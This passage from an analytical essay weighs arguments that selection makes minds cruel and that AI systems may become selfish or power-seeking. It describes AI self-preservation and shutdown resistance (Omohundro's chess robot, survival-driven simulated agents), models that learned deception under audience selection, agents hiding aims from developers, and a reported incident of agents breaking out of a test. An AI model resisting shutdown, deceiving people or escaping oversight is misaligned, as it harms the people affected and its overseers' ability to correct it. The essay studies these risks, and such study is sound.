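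Mistrust can also spread too far. Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile, so that a powerful mind with slightly different values could create a future worth almost nothing. Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism*, applies this argument to humans. Some of his friends would happily spend eternity in a machine that gave them perfect experiences, which Yudkowsky counts as a worthless future. If small differences are fatal, we should each fear our friends, and even our own future selves, who may change their minds after reading a book. Carlsmith does not accept this conclusion, and he thinks that plenty of humans would do far better with great power than an AI that wanted only paperclips. His example shows that an argument for distrusting every mind unlike one's own needs an account of how much difference is too much, which the examples of the bear and the wasp do not provide.

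The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen, in *Notes on deep atheism* (2025), finds the term "deep atheism" misleading, because a person could believe in God and think him cruel, as C. S. Lewis feared after his wife died of cancer. He offers "cosmic pessimist" as an imperfect alternative. (It also avoids the odd idea of mistrusting nature, when we usually mistrust people.) Nielsen calls himself an optimistic cosmist. He grants that the universe looks indifferent, but he finds it surprising and important that small physical systems such as humans can understand their surroundings and build friendly places within them, with immune systems, courts and food for billions.

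Nielsen also asks whether friendliness might be peculiar to some life on Earth. Many mammals show it, while a shark shows little and an amoeba less. Perhaps it is an accident of one branch of life on one planet, in which case we should not expect it in aliens. Or perhaps it is so useful that it tends to evolve wherever competition is fierce enough. He does not choose between these possibilities. He uses lions to illustrate what such friendliness might be like, since they seem to sort the world into friends, prey and animals that do not interest them.

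### Three hypotheses about selected minds

We can put some numbers on the disagreement. Here are three hypotheses about what minds shaped by selection are typically like:

- They **want harm** for its own sake.
- They are **indifferent** to others' suffering, whoever the others are.
- They **care conditionally**, about relatives, partners or members of their group, and not much about anyone else.

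If we start with no preference among the three hypotheses, each gets a probability of one third. To update with Bayes' rule, we multiply each hypothesis's probability by the chance of seeing the evidence if that hypothesis were true, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

The evidence is that predation is common. Minds that want harm would very likely produce it, with a probability of, say, 0.95. But indifferent animals would hunt too, because meat is food. So would animals that care conditionally, since a deer is neither a wolf's relative nor its partner, and a wolf that loves her pups has an extra reason to kill the deer. In both of these cases, the probability of common predation might be 0.90. These numbers are invented, and readers can replace them with their own.

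A second observation is that many animals care for young or help companions even when this leaves them somewhat worse off. This would be unlikely if minds typically wanted harm (0.2) and likely if they cared conditionally (0.9). Indifference falls in between (0.5), because an animal can feed its young by responding to a begging cry, as the reed warbler does, without caring how they feel.

| | Start | Chance of common predation | After predation | Chance of common helping | After both |
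|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Want harm | 33.3% | 0.95 | 34.5% | 0.2 | 13.1% |
| Indifferent | 33.3% | 0.90 | 32.7% | 0.5 | 31.0% |
| Care conditionally | 33.3% | 0.90 | 32.7% | 0.9 | 55.9% |

Predation raises the probability that selected minds want harm by only about one percentage point, because all three hypotheses lead us to expect it. Helping changes the probability much more, because it is more likely under some hypotheses than others. Even someone who began 80% sure that selected minds want harm, and split the rest evenly between the other two hypotheses, would be only 55% sure after considering both kinds of evidence.

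The result for indifference is less secure. If indifferent animals would help as often as caring ones, their chance of helping should be 0.9 instead of 0.5. Indifference and conditional care are then equally likely, at about 45% each, and wanting harm falls to about 10%. The assumption isn't far-fetched, because the *Homo moralis* agents in the economic models cooperate without any sympathy. Helping behaviour like this counts against the strong conclusion with either set of numbers, but we need the kind of evidence that the urocortin-3 experiments provide about mice to decide between indifference and care.

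The example is also a simplification because it is about what minds are *typically* like. Selection might produce minds that want harm in some lineages and minds that care in others, and it would then be more useful to ask which conditions produce each kind. Hamilton's rule and the preference models both suggest that conditions matter a great deal.

### How many separate cases nature provides

Counting more predatory species does not strengthen the evidence from predation, because we would learn nothing more about predators' motives. If we wrongly treated each species as independent evidence, 100 species would multiply the ratio of 0.95 to 0.90 by itself 100 times, giving a factor of about 223. That would be enough to raise the probability that minds want harm from one third to more than 99%.

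One problem with the count is that species are not independent. The 40 or so species of wild cat all hunt because they inherited hunting from a common ancestor, so they are closer to one case than to 40. Biologists who compare species therefore try to work out how many times a trait arose separately, as Lukas and Huchard did when they reconstructed the history of infanticide.

Predation has evolved separately in animals as different as spiders, sharks and cats. Cooperation has also evolved repeatedly. Ants and termites evolved sterile workers separately, and the ancestors of animals, land plants and brown algae each evolved bodies made of many cells. But a trait can arise many times for different reasons. Even when the reason is the same, as with spiders and cats that both hunt for food, the animals need not want the same things.

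All of these lineages also share an ancestor and evolved on one planet. Among animals that seem intelligent, octopuses are about as distantly related to us as any, since our last common ancestor lived more than 500 million years ago and probably resembled a small worm. In many octopus species the female guards her eggs without eating and dies around the time they hatch. Octopuses also eat one another, so their behavior gives some support both to the view that evolved minds are universally savage and to the view that they are universally caring.

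José María Gómez and his colleagues used the mammal family tree to predict lethal violence among humans in *The phylogenetic roots of human lethal violence*, published in Nature in 2016. They gathered causes of death for 1,024 mammal species and calculated the percentage of deaths in each species caused by its own members. Closely related species tended to have similar percentages, so the researchers could estimate the human percentage from our position on the tree.

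The estimate was 2% of deaths. For mammals as a whole, the ancestral figure was about 0.3%, so humans belong to an unusually violent branch. Gómez and his colleagues compared their estimate with records from about 600 human populations, from prehistoric burial sites to modern states. The figure for prehistoric bands and tribes was also about 2%. It was higher in many later periods and is much lower in modern states with police and courts.

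The match with prehistory is striking but should be treated with care. Many killings leave no mark on a skeleton, and mass graves are more likely to attract archaeologists than ordinary ones. The figure for each species also combines different kinds of killing, including infanticide and fights between adults. Among the primates in *Origins of violence*, infanticide was much more widespread than the killing of adults, so two species with the same overall percentage may be violent in different ways. Chimpanzees and bonobos, our two closest living relatives, differ greatly in how often they kill, so we should be cautious about predicting how violent one species is from its close relatives.

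Even if we accept the estimate, it gives little support to premise 4. It measures how often killing occurs, not whether the killers were hungry, frightened or cruel. The human rate has also changed greatly within a few thousand years, far too quickly for genetic evolution to be the main reason, so politics can evidently change it a lot despite our ancestry. Most importantly, the method estimates a species' rate from the rates of its relatives, and it can't produce an estimate for aliens or AI systems because they have no place on the mammal family tree.

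The argument is usually about minds that can think about what they want, which reduces the sample still further because hardly any animals clearly can. A male bear that kills cubs has probably never considered whether he should. Humans do consider such questions, and many of us are horrified by what we find in nature. Darwin was troubled by the wasps, Ng founded a field to study animal suffering, and Yudkowsky objects to what elephants suffer. Selection produced these three men and also the people who disagree with them.

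Reflection does not necessarily make minds kind. People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, and most people who eat the meat do not hate the animals. They care about some creatures and give others little weight, which fits conditional care quite well. Condemning cruelty may also depend on culture. Nielsen mentions the historian Tom Holland, who argues that ideas from the Christian gospels reshaped how the whole world thinks about kindness. If Holland is right, another reflective species with a different history might never object to what wasps do. We cannot learn from one species how often reflection widens concern, but humans do show that a mind produced by selection can reject much of what selection does.

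### Instrumental convergence

A mind with a harmless goal might still be dangerous. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would tend to develop some of the same habits. Unless its designers are careful, for example, a robot built to play chess may resist being switched off, because it can't win games once it is off. It may also acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, since more computing power would help it win more games.

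The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, **instrumental convergence**, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He claimed that some instrumental goals are useful for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His examples include staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and gaining resources. He also claimed that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, an idea that also underlies Carlsmith's mistrust of intelligence.

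A small model shows why convergence might occur. Suppose an agent can either be switched off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If we know nothing about its goal, and each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, it will prefer to stay on in three cases out of four. If staying on gives it 99 outcomes to choose from, that rises to 99 cases out of 100. Alexander Turner and his colleagues proved much more general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021).

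Critics object to two of the model's assumptions. Engineers do not pick goals at random, and they could try to give an agent a goal that favours switching off when asked. The theorems also assume that agents choose perfectly, but a trained system may have learned habits that are not the best way to achieve any goal. Turner himself has since stressed this second limitation.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested Bostrom's list with decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). Even assuming random desires, he found only some of the tendencies Bostrom predicted. Agents were biased towards keeping their desires, leaving less to chance and having more choices later, but had no general bias towards the other items on the list. Gallow concluded that the argument gives at best weak support to the fear of catastrophe. Carlsmith takes the risk from AI seriously, but he too considers it open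 to question whether smart enough agents will generally seek power.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney takes a middle position. He thinks the claim about power contains some truth but may not help us predict much, because we often cannot say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what it wants. The claim is more useful for predicting what an agent will do if it has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power. An example with invented numbers suggests why. Suppose a system can get 60 units of what it wants by trading with people, or 100 by overpowering them, but gets nothing if it tries the second and fails. If it is indifferent to people, it will do better by trading unless its chance of overpowering them is above 60%.

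Indifference is a premise of this argument, not its conclusion. A system that cared a great deal about people might also seek more computing power, but it would not take it from a hospital. So the argument predicts harm only if a system's goals give people too little weight and the system expects to gain more by harming them than by cooperating. Whether an AI system's goals give people enough weight depends on how its developers chose and trained it.

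Evidence from nature therefore makes little difference to how strong the argument is. Whether male bears kill cubs out of malice or by mistake does not change how likely Omohundro's chess robot is to resist being switched off. People can worry about the robot without citing animal cruelty, and those who reject the inference from cruel animals to cruel machines still have to explain what is wrong with the reasoning about the robot.

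## Whether selection among AI systems would produce the same motives

Omohundro's chess robot reasons that it should preserve itself. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks made an argument that applies premise 4 to machines and doesn't require them to work anything out. If people keep and copy the systems that are hardest to remove, such systems will become common, as the cub-killers did among the 100 imaginary bears.

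### Hendrycks's argument

The argument has five steps:

1. AI systems meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection.
2. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour.
3. The conditions that lead animals to help each other will mostly not lead AI systems to help people.
4. Competition between companies and between armies will weaken people's control over which systems spread.
5. So the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

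Step 1 is easy to accept. Developers make many different systems, build new ones by modifying old ones, and withdraw those that few people use. Hendrycks also expects AI systems to help design their successors, and generations could then follow one another in minutes instead of decades.

To see why step 2 might hold, suppose one company tells its AI agent (a program that acts on its behalf) never to break the law, while a rival tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. The two agents will usually act the same way, but occasionally they will have a chance to commit a profitable crime undetected, and only the rival's agent will take it. The rival grows, and other firms copy its agent. Selection also favors programs that are hard to replace. One that runs a firm's payroll, inventory and email is more likely to still be in use next year than one that does a single job.

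Step 3 covers the known ways that helping can evolve. AI systems resemble each other far more than they resemble us, so kinship gives them no reason to favour people. Reciprocal help pays only if the other party can return it, and once AI systems do everything better and more cheaply than we do, we will have little to offer, however often we interact. Selection between groups won't favour helping people either if teams made up only of AI systems beat mixed teams, which Hendrycks compares to a jury of adults and toddlers.

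In step 4, a firm that checks every decision its agent makes is slower than one that doesn't, so after a few months without an accident, the people in charge start to see the checks as a waste of money.

Hendrycks defines "selfish" by behaviour: a system is selfish if it acts in ways that spread its own information, such as its code or habits, to the detriment of others, whether or not it intends to. A translation program that puts a human translator out of work can be selfish in this sense, and so can a liver fluke. But Hendrycks also concludes that selfish systems will have no motivation to cooperate with people. This claim about motives doesn't follow from the definition, since the translation program may have spread because it was useful to its customers.

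The argument therefore supports at most the weak conclusion, and only with further premises. The danger it describes could still be real. Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao also warn about evolving AI in their 2026 paper, *Selfishness Is Not the Reason Evolutionary AI Is Dangerous*.

### How much AI development resembles evolution in the wild

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they think little follows from this, because the conditions are minimal and processes can meet them to different degrees. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's 2009 framework of **Darwinian spaces**, in which each dimension is one way a process can be more or less like a textbook case of natural selection. One dimension is how accurately offspring copy their parents. Another is how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck.

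AI development is a long way from the textbook case on several dimensions that Boudry and Friederich discuss:

| | Wild bears | Pedigree dogs | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of new variants | Mutation and the mixing of parents' genes | The same | Mostly deliberate changes by engineers |
| Who passes on traits | Two parents | Two parents | Any earlier model, including a competitor's |
| Size of each change | Usually small | Usually small | Small or very large |
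| Who decides which variants to copy | Nobody | Breeders | Developers, influenced by customers |

Boudry and Friederich say that natural selection "loses traction" when developers share improvements freely, because there are no longer separate lineages to compete. But sharing can also speed up evolution. Bacteria often become resistant to an antibiotic by picking up a gene that an unrelated bacterium evolved. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes the worry that an AI system could do something similar, by predicting what it needs to replicate and then finding code that does it.

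The most important difference is who chooses. Breeding counts as natural selection under Lewontin's definition, but Hendrycks's evidence that selection makes creatures selfish comes mostly from the wild. Boudry and Friederich accuse him of switching between the broad definition and selection in the wild. Dog breeders have often selected for meekness and obedience, and people usually kill a dog that attacks them, or at least don't breed from it. Step 3 has the same weakness. Spaniels have spread all over the world because people like them, even though they are not their owners' relatives and may do no useful work.

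Biologists usually count an animal as domesticated if people control its reproduction, and as feral if it has escaped that control. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. AI models are domesticated in this sense because people control how new ones are made. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself and competing with its rivals. Being domesticated does not make AI models safe, since drones would also be domesticated if an army built them and kept the designs that killed most efficiently.

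### Foxes bred for tameness

The best-known experiment on domestication began in Siberia in 1959, when the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev set out to breed tame foxes. He started with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms. An experimenter offered each pup food by hand while trying to stroke it, and scored its reaction. Belyaev's team then bred only from the tamest, typically no more than 5% of the males and about 20% of the females. They did not train the foxes, because they wanted to know the effect of breeding alone.

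Lyudmila Trut, who led the experiment after Belyaev's death, reported the results in 1999. The team classed pups as "elite" if they whimpered for attention and sniffed and licked people as dogs do. Elite pups made up 18% of the tenth generation, 35% by the twentieth, and 70% to 80% by the time Trut wrote, after 30 to 35 generations.

The team selected on behaviour and seems to have produced a motive, since elite foxes seek people out rather than just tolerate them. This supports premise 3, though in a direction its defenders seldom mention. The motive is also narrow. Nobody tested the pups with hens, so we have no reason to think elite foxes would be any gentler towards hens than other foxes are.

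Kathryn Lord, Greger Larson and their colleagues criticised the usual account of the experiment in 2020. The foxes descended from animals on fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had been breeding foxes since the 19th century, so they were not wild when Belyaev got them. Some probably already had the spotted coats that later writers presented as a by-product of tameness. This makes the experiment poor evidence that tameness brings other changes with it, and we can't tell from it how quickly truly wild foxes would respond. The criticism doesn't cast much doubt on the main result, because the Siberian team also bred a separate line of foxes for aggression, and those foxes became more aggressive.

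A fox doesn't know why someone is offering it food, but an AI system might understand how its developers decide which systems to keep. If it had selfish aims, it could hide them until the decision was over. Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish system would try this, but they object that the argument is circular because it assumes the system is already selfish. For a Darwinian explanation to work, selfishness would have to build up gradually over many generations without developers ever noticing and selecting against it.

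This is a fair answer to Hendrycks, whose claim is about what selection produces. It is less reassuring about AI as a whole, because a system could acquire an aim worth hiding in some other way, such as by working out that staying switched on would help it finish its task. Boudry and Friederich don't rule this out, but they leave it aside because natural selection would not be the cause.

Developers also don't choose freely, since they have to sell what they make. Boudry and Friederich compare AI with aviation and nuclear energy, two other risky technologies that developed under competition. Airlines compete fiercely, and flying has become very safe, partly because crashes are widely reported. I expect competition to do more damage where customers can't easily see what they are getting.

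### Breeders and ecosystems

*Evolvable AI*, published in PNAS in April 2026 by the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, takes up the evolutionary argument again. It considers AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. It distinguishes **breeder scenarios**, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from **ecosystem scenarios**, in which selection arises in an open environment that nobody controls.

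In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry noted that this is close to his own distinction between domestication and blind evolution. He then sent PNAS a short commentary arguing that the three had overstated how near a dangerous Darwinian process is, and they replied in July.

In their *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry say that even breeding can go wrong, because developers judge complex systems by outward behaviour and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. For a hypothetical model that fails catastrophically once in 100,000 uses, a test of 10,000 uses has about a 90% chance of finding no failures. Over a billion uses, the model would fail about 10,000 times.

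Boudry answers that breeders have always worked like this, choosing dogs by observing them for thousands of years without knowing what a gene was. He is right about the history, but a developer may put the same model in millions of places at once, while a bad-tempered dog can bite only the people near it. The comparison with dogs is reassuring about failures common enough for breeders to notice, but much less so about rare ones.

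The two sides also disagree about how near the ecosystem scenario is. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and others in which AI systems broke into computers and installed copies there. They acknowledge that this is not yet evolution. If every copy is identical, there is no variation for selection to act on.

*Getting Back to Nature*, a review of research on feral animals and plants, explains that domestication can leave a species less able to live without people, but that domestic species do still go feral. A large AI model needs expensive computers and a lot of electricity, so an escaped one might at first struggle to survive, like a chihuahua in a forest. A model that is good at breaking into computers would have less trouble finding ones to run on.

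Müller and colleagues conclude that governments should act now, on the precautionary principle that uncertainty doesn't justify delay when the harm could be irreversible. Boudry thinks this principle has a bad record because it has led countries, for example, to reject nuclear power and burn fossil fuels that killed far more people. He allows that catastrophic risks may need a special rule. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators can't treat the two scenarios differently until they have some way to measure when a system has become able to evolve.

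Both sides still agree that AI systems would be dangerous if they reproduced and competed without supervision. Boudry and Friederich accept Hendrycks's warning in that case, and Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild. Szathmáry and his co-authors want human control over the reproduction of AI systems to be "absolute and complete", according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where he works.

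None of them needs to assume that the escaped systems would be malicious. Boudry compares the systems to a virus, which doesn't want to kill anyone. He finds some comfort in the fact that parasites hardly ever wipe out their hosts and that viruses often become milder. But a parasite that wipes out its hosts usually dies with them, and escaped AI systems would have a similar reason to spare us only while they needed people to keep the power stations running.

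### What machine learning selects

In *The Resource Frame* (2026), the engineer Eric Drexler asks what is selected when people develop AI. Natural selection acts on whole animals, which live or die. In machine learning, training adjusts a model's parameters, and researchers keep or discard designs, training methods and datasets. Selection at each of these levels depends on how well the system does its tasks, and no system is rewarded for continuing to exist. A bear that dies young passes nothing on to later bears, but a training algorithm can use even a bad set of parameters to calculate which way to adjust them.

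Knowledge can also outlast the individual system that acquired it. If a company runs 1,000 delivery robots and combines what they learn into shared updates, it can scrap any one robot and the others will keep what it learned. Drexler concludes that a drive for self-preservation doesn't appear by default. He expects AI systems to show what he calls responsive agency, applying intelligence to a task when somebody asks.

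One objection is that whole systems do face selection after training, because companies keep the ones that customers like. When OpenAI replaced its model GPT-4o in August 2025, it brought the model back for paying customers after many users complained. GPT-4o stayed available a little longer because people had become attached to it, which did not require it to want anything. This seems consistent with the view of Drexler, who compares AI development to the breeding of domestic animals and thinks the main danger is that selection will favour systems that please people in ways that are bad for them, as some social media already does.

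He also accepts the argument for instrumental convergence, but only for systems that really act on final goals. He says he needs only to show that a safe design exists, which is enough to refute his opponents' claim that every sufficiently capable AI will be dangerous. This leaves open whether companies will choose the safe design if a riskier one earns more money.

Boudry goes further and denies that today's chatbots deceive anyone. In biology, deception benefits the deceiver's survival or reproduction. A moth with false eyes on its wings knows nothing about them, but its genes spread when they fool predators. A deployed chatbot gains no such benefit, so Boudry thinks it only appears to deceive.

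I think this relies on the wrong test. A man who lies about his age to get a job is deceiving his employer even if he never has children, because the lie depends on his motive, not on whether he passes on his genes. A system with no reproductive interests could still have an aim that misleading someone would help it achieve. Boudry's better argument is that AI systems have only narrow aims that depend on the task and the moment. One of his readers replied that agents already pursue goals for an hour or more, that this period is growing quickly, and that coherent long-term goals may follow. If the reader is right, Boudry's argument describes the systems people have built so far, not a permanent feature of AI.

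### Values without a body to maintain

The systems theorist Francis Heylighen traces values to a living thing's need, older than brains, to keep rebuilding itself out of food and energy. If it stops, it dies, so some things really are good or bad for it. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) describes how animals evolved inner substitutes for natural selection, such as a sense of taste that rejects poisonous berries.

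Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, don't rebuild themselves, and Heylighen says their goals come from the user's requests. He concludes that they have no motivation of their own to survive or dominate. But he thinks they absorb human values from the text they learn from, and that the real task is to get them to apply those values intelligently.

Heylighen's history of animal values may well be right, but it shows only one way values can arise. The self-preserving program is a counterexample, since it never had a body to maintain. Heylighen also defines values as systematic preferences, or criteria for consistently choosing some options over others. By that definition, a model that consistently resisted deletion would value its own existence, wherever the preference came from. People's writing also contains plenty of ambition and spite, which models could absorb along with kindness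 if they learn values from text.

Heylighen also rejects instrumental convergence. He says no real agent maximises anything in the way he thinks the argument requires, because finding the best action in the real world would mean considering impossibly many outcomes. But a chess program can't consider every possible game either, and it still beats every human player. Similarly, the coffee robot wouldn't need to work out the entire future to see a reason to stay switched on.

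### Agents that went bankrupt

This dispute has mostly gone on without experiments. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes a small simulation in which AI agents undergo selection. Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. In each round, all the agents had to solve the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). They all used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the question.

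Every agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for each answer, right or wrong. In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In another, they paid no fines but were charged 1 unit for each **token** they produced. (A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.) An agent with a negative balance went bankrupt, and the model created its replacement by rewriting the system prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. For comparison, Pilgrim and colleagues ran a third version without money, in which they replaced two randomly chosen agents each round with rewritten copies of others.

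They did ten runs of each version, with these average results:

| | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No money, random removal | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The two markets moved in opposite directions because of their payment rules. With fines, an agent must get 80% of its answers right to break even, and one that gets 37% right loses 215 units a round on average. With token charges, an agent that gives a wrong number in 50 tokens makes a profit, while one that uses 309 tokens loses 209 units a round and goes bankrupt in its fifth round, even if all its answers are correct.

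Accuracy fell in the token market although accuracy itself had no price. Language models do better at arithmetic when they write out their working, so when selection removed the long answers, it also removed most of the correct ones. Accuracy and token use were what biologists call correlated traits, with a correlation of 0.82 across all 1,751 agents.

Selection occurred here without a matching preference in the agents. They had no memory and, like the model that rewrote the prompts, received no information about the payments, the bankruptcies or how the agents were doing. So no agent could have been trying to save money, and none had a reason to want wrong answers. The language model stayed the same throughout, and only the instructions in circulation changed. Late prompts in the token market included "Silence is mandatory", while those in the market with fines included "Double-check your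 calculations".

The final agents in the token market were in a sense indifferent to the truth, since nothing in the quoted instructions gave accuracy any weight. But this indifference doesn't explain the market's result, because selection produced both the result and the instructions.

In the version without money, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, possibly because the model tends to make prompts more elaborate whenever it rewrites them. With only ten runs, the rise could also be due to chance. If the tendency is real, selection in the token market was strong enough to overcome it.

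The experiment shows that such an effect is possible, not that it is common. Pilgrim and colleagues used one model and one kind of task, and they chose a pair of traits they already knew were linked. Boudry and Friederich could also say that this is just bad breeding, since people wrote the payment rules. A customer who checked a few of the sums would soon go elsewhere. Pilgrim and colleagues agree that poor answers are less likely to succeed where customers check them, but in some kinds of work customers can't or don't. The researchers could also read what their agents had inherited, because it was in English, whereas nobody can read a model's parameters that way.

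### Agents that cooperate, deceive and flatter

Selection among AI agents sometimes makes them more cooperative. Pilgrim and colleagues describe an experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes (2024), in which agents played a game of giving over ten generations. The best-performing half of each generation survived, and new agents received their advice. Cooperation increased among agents that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decreased among those that used GPT-4o, and did not reliably increase among those that used Gemini 1.5. The rules were the same for all of them, so the effect of selection depended heavily on the starting model.

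Pilgrim and colleagues also cite less encouraging work. Zonghao Ying and others (2026) let agents bid for contracts and revise their own instructions after reflecting on their performance. The agents began to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so. They learned individually and were not selected from a population, but their behaviour is "selfish" in Hendrycks's sense.

Batu El and James Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, then learned from the versions that audience members chose. Although El and Zou had instructed the models to be truthful, a 6.3% rise in sales came with 14% more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% rise in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation.

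The models needn't have wanted to deceive anyone. Suppose that 20% of a model's drafts exaggerate, and that those drafts are 1.2 times as likely to win, the same advantage the imaginary bears got from killing cubs. About 23% of the winning drafts will exaggerate, and a model that learns to imitate them will exaggerate more than before. If the audience had preferred modesty, the same procedure would have made the models more modest. The result is closer to Drexler's worry about systems that please people than to the fear of systems that want to dominate them.

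### A survival instinct, or an imitation of one

In 2025 Atsushi Masumori and Takashi Ikegami put agents run by language models in a simulated world, where they died when they ran out of energy. The agents could gather food, share it, reproduce or attack each other, and the researchers did not tell them to survive. When food was plentiful, agents often shared it and reproduced. When it was extremely scarce, agents run by some of the strongest models attacked others in more than 80% of cases. In another test, the researchers told agents to fetch treasure that lay beyond a deadly patch of poison. The share that obeyed fell from 100% without the poison to as little as 33% with it.

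These agents behaved as though they wanted to live, but selection in the simulation doesn't explain why, because they used ready-made models that behaved this way from the start. A likely source is the human-written text the models learned from, since most people want to live. Stories about starving characters, for example, often include a fight over food. Drexler calls this mimicry, and he thinks habits learned this way depend on context and are easier to change than a drive that organises the whole system.

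Researchers could test this by describing the same world without words such as "energy" and "death". If the agents then stopped attacking each other, they had probably been continuing a familiar kind of story. If they kept attacking, their behaviour would depend less on those words, though they might still recognise the situation. In the treasure test, an agent that expected the poison to kill it on the way also had no chance of bringing the treasure back, so its refusal to go may have been a judgement about the task and not a wish to live. Researchers could separate these two explanations by letting an agent complete the delivery and die afterwards.

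A motive acquired by imitation can still be real, though. A child who learns from her parents to fear dogs is really afraid of them. If a model copied self-preservation from human text, but kept protecting itself in many settings, under different descriptions and even when this interfered with its task, it would have a real preference for survival. The simulation doesn't show that any model has such a preference. If an agent harmed someone while only imitating, the distinction wouldn't matter much to that person.

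One reader of Boudry's essay saw self-preservation in a real incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by understanding how the test's scoring program worked, not by stealing the answers. That very narrow aim has no obvious connection to survival or dominance, but it was enough to lead them to break into another company's computers.

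## The difference between evolutionary fitness and moral value

Suppose the argument from cruelty in nature succeeded, and every mind shaped by selection wanted to hurt or dominate others. We would have good reason to fear such minds, but no reason yet to think they were right. Some people go further and say that whatever wins in the long run is good, or that nothing except winning could decide what is good.

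### From "is" to "ought"

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume complained that moral writers describe how things are and then suddenly begin to say how things ought to be, without explaining how the second follows from the first.

If selection made a male bear want to kill cubs, it doesn't follow that it is right for him to kill them. That conclusion needs another premise, such as "whatever selection makes an animal want is right". But selection also made the cub's mother want to keep it alive, so the same premise implies both that the cub ought to die and that it ought to live. We could avoid the contradiction by saying that killing is right for him and protecting is right for her, but then "right" means little more than "wanted".

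People who condemn the bear also need a moral premise, because the cub's suffering shows that killing it is bad only if suffering is bad. Hardly anyone disputes that premise, so it is easy to rely on it without noticing.

In 1964 the philosopher John Searle made the best-known attempt to derive an "ought" from an "is". He argued that if Jones says "I promise to pay you five dollars", Jones has placed himself under an obligation, so he ought to pay. Critics replied that this works only for people who already accept that promises are binding. Even if Searle was right, his argument doesn't apply to natural selection, which involves no promise that could create an obligation.

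Hume's point is about logical inference, and it leaves open what goodness is. Water is H₂O, though nobody could work that out just by thinking about the word "water". Goodness might likewise turn out to be some natural fact, but somebody would then have to show that this fact is fitness rather than, say, happiness.

### Should we follow nature?

John Stuart Mill's essay "Nature", published posthumously in 1874, distinguishes two meanings of the word. "Nature" can mean everything that happens, including whatever people do. We can't help following nature in that sense, so there is no point in advising anyone to do it. The word can also mean whatever happens without human interference. Mill argued that following nature in this sense would be irrational, because people build bridges and drain marshes precisely to improve on it, and immoral, because nature starves, freezes and burns people, and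 does almost everything for which we hang or imprison one another.

The best reply is that Mill missed a third meaning of "nature". In *Natural Goodness* (2001), Philippa Foot argued that each kind of living thing has its own way of life, and that we can judge an individual by it. A wolf that eats with the pack but never joins the hunt is defective, much as a lame wolf is. Humans depend on each other too, so a cruel or dishonest person is defective in a similar way.

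Foot's standard judges an animal by the life of its own species. This gives "natural" a meaning that could matter to ethics, but it doesn't help much with male brown bears that kill cubs. If killing cubs is part of how these males reproduce, a male that never did it might be defective. The standard therefore can't show that there is anything wrong with a species whose whole way of life is cruel.

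Herbert Spencer, who coined the phrase "survival of the fittest", argued in *The Data of Ethics* (1879) that conduct becomes better as it becomes more evolved, meaning that it does more to lengthen and enrich the lives of the agent, his children and other people. He expected people to eventually enjoy helping each other so much that it would no longer feel like a duty.

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore argued that Spencer slid from "more evolved" to "better" without defending the step. He called the mistake of identifying goodness with a natural property the **naturalistic fallacy**. Whether the property is being more evolved, being pleasant or leaving more descendants, we can always ask, without sounding confused, whether a thing that has it is good. If "good" simply meant "more evolved", asking whether a more evolved thing is good would be like asking whether a bachelor is unmarried.

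Spencer has a reasonable defence, which Moore partly recognised. Spencer said openly that life is good because it brings more pleasure than pain, so he may have valued evolution only as a means to that surplus of pleasure. If so, his ethics depends on two claims, that pleasure is good and that evolution tends to increase it. The second is a factual claim, and Ng's bullfrog example makes it look doubtful.

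Moore's open-question argument is also weaker than it looks. Someone who knows no chemistry can sensibly ask whether water is H₂O, even though it is. Goodness could likewise be a natural property even if we can sensibly ask whether it is, but that gives us no reason to think it is the property of being more evolved.

### Condemning nature

In his 1893 Oxford lecture "Evolution and Ethics", Thomas Henry Huxley, Darwin's most famous defender, said he thought the word "fittest" had misled people because it sounds like "best". If the northern hemisphere cooled, he said, the fittest organisms might be lichens and the microscopic plants that turn snow red. He argued that a society makes moral progress by fighting the "cosmic process" of struggle and selection, much as a gardener keeps out weeds.

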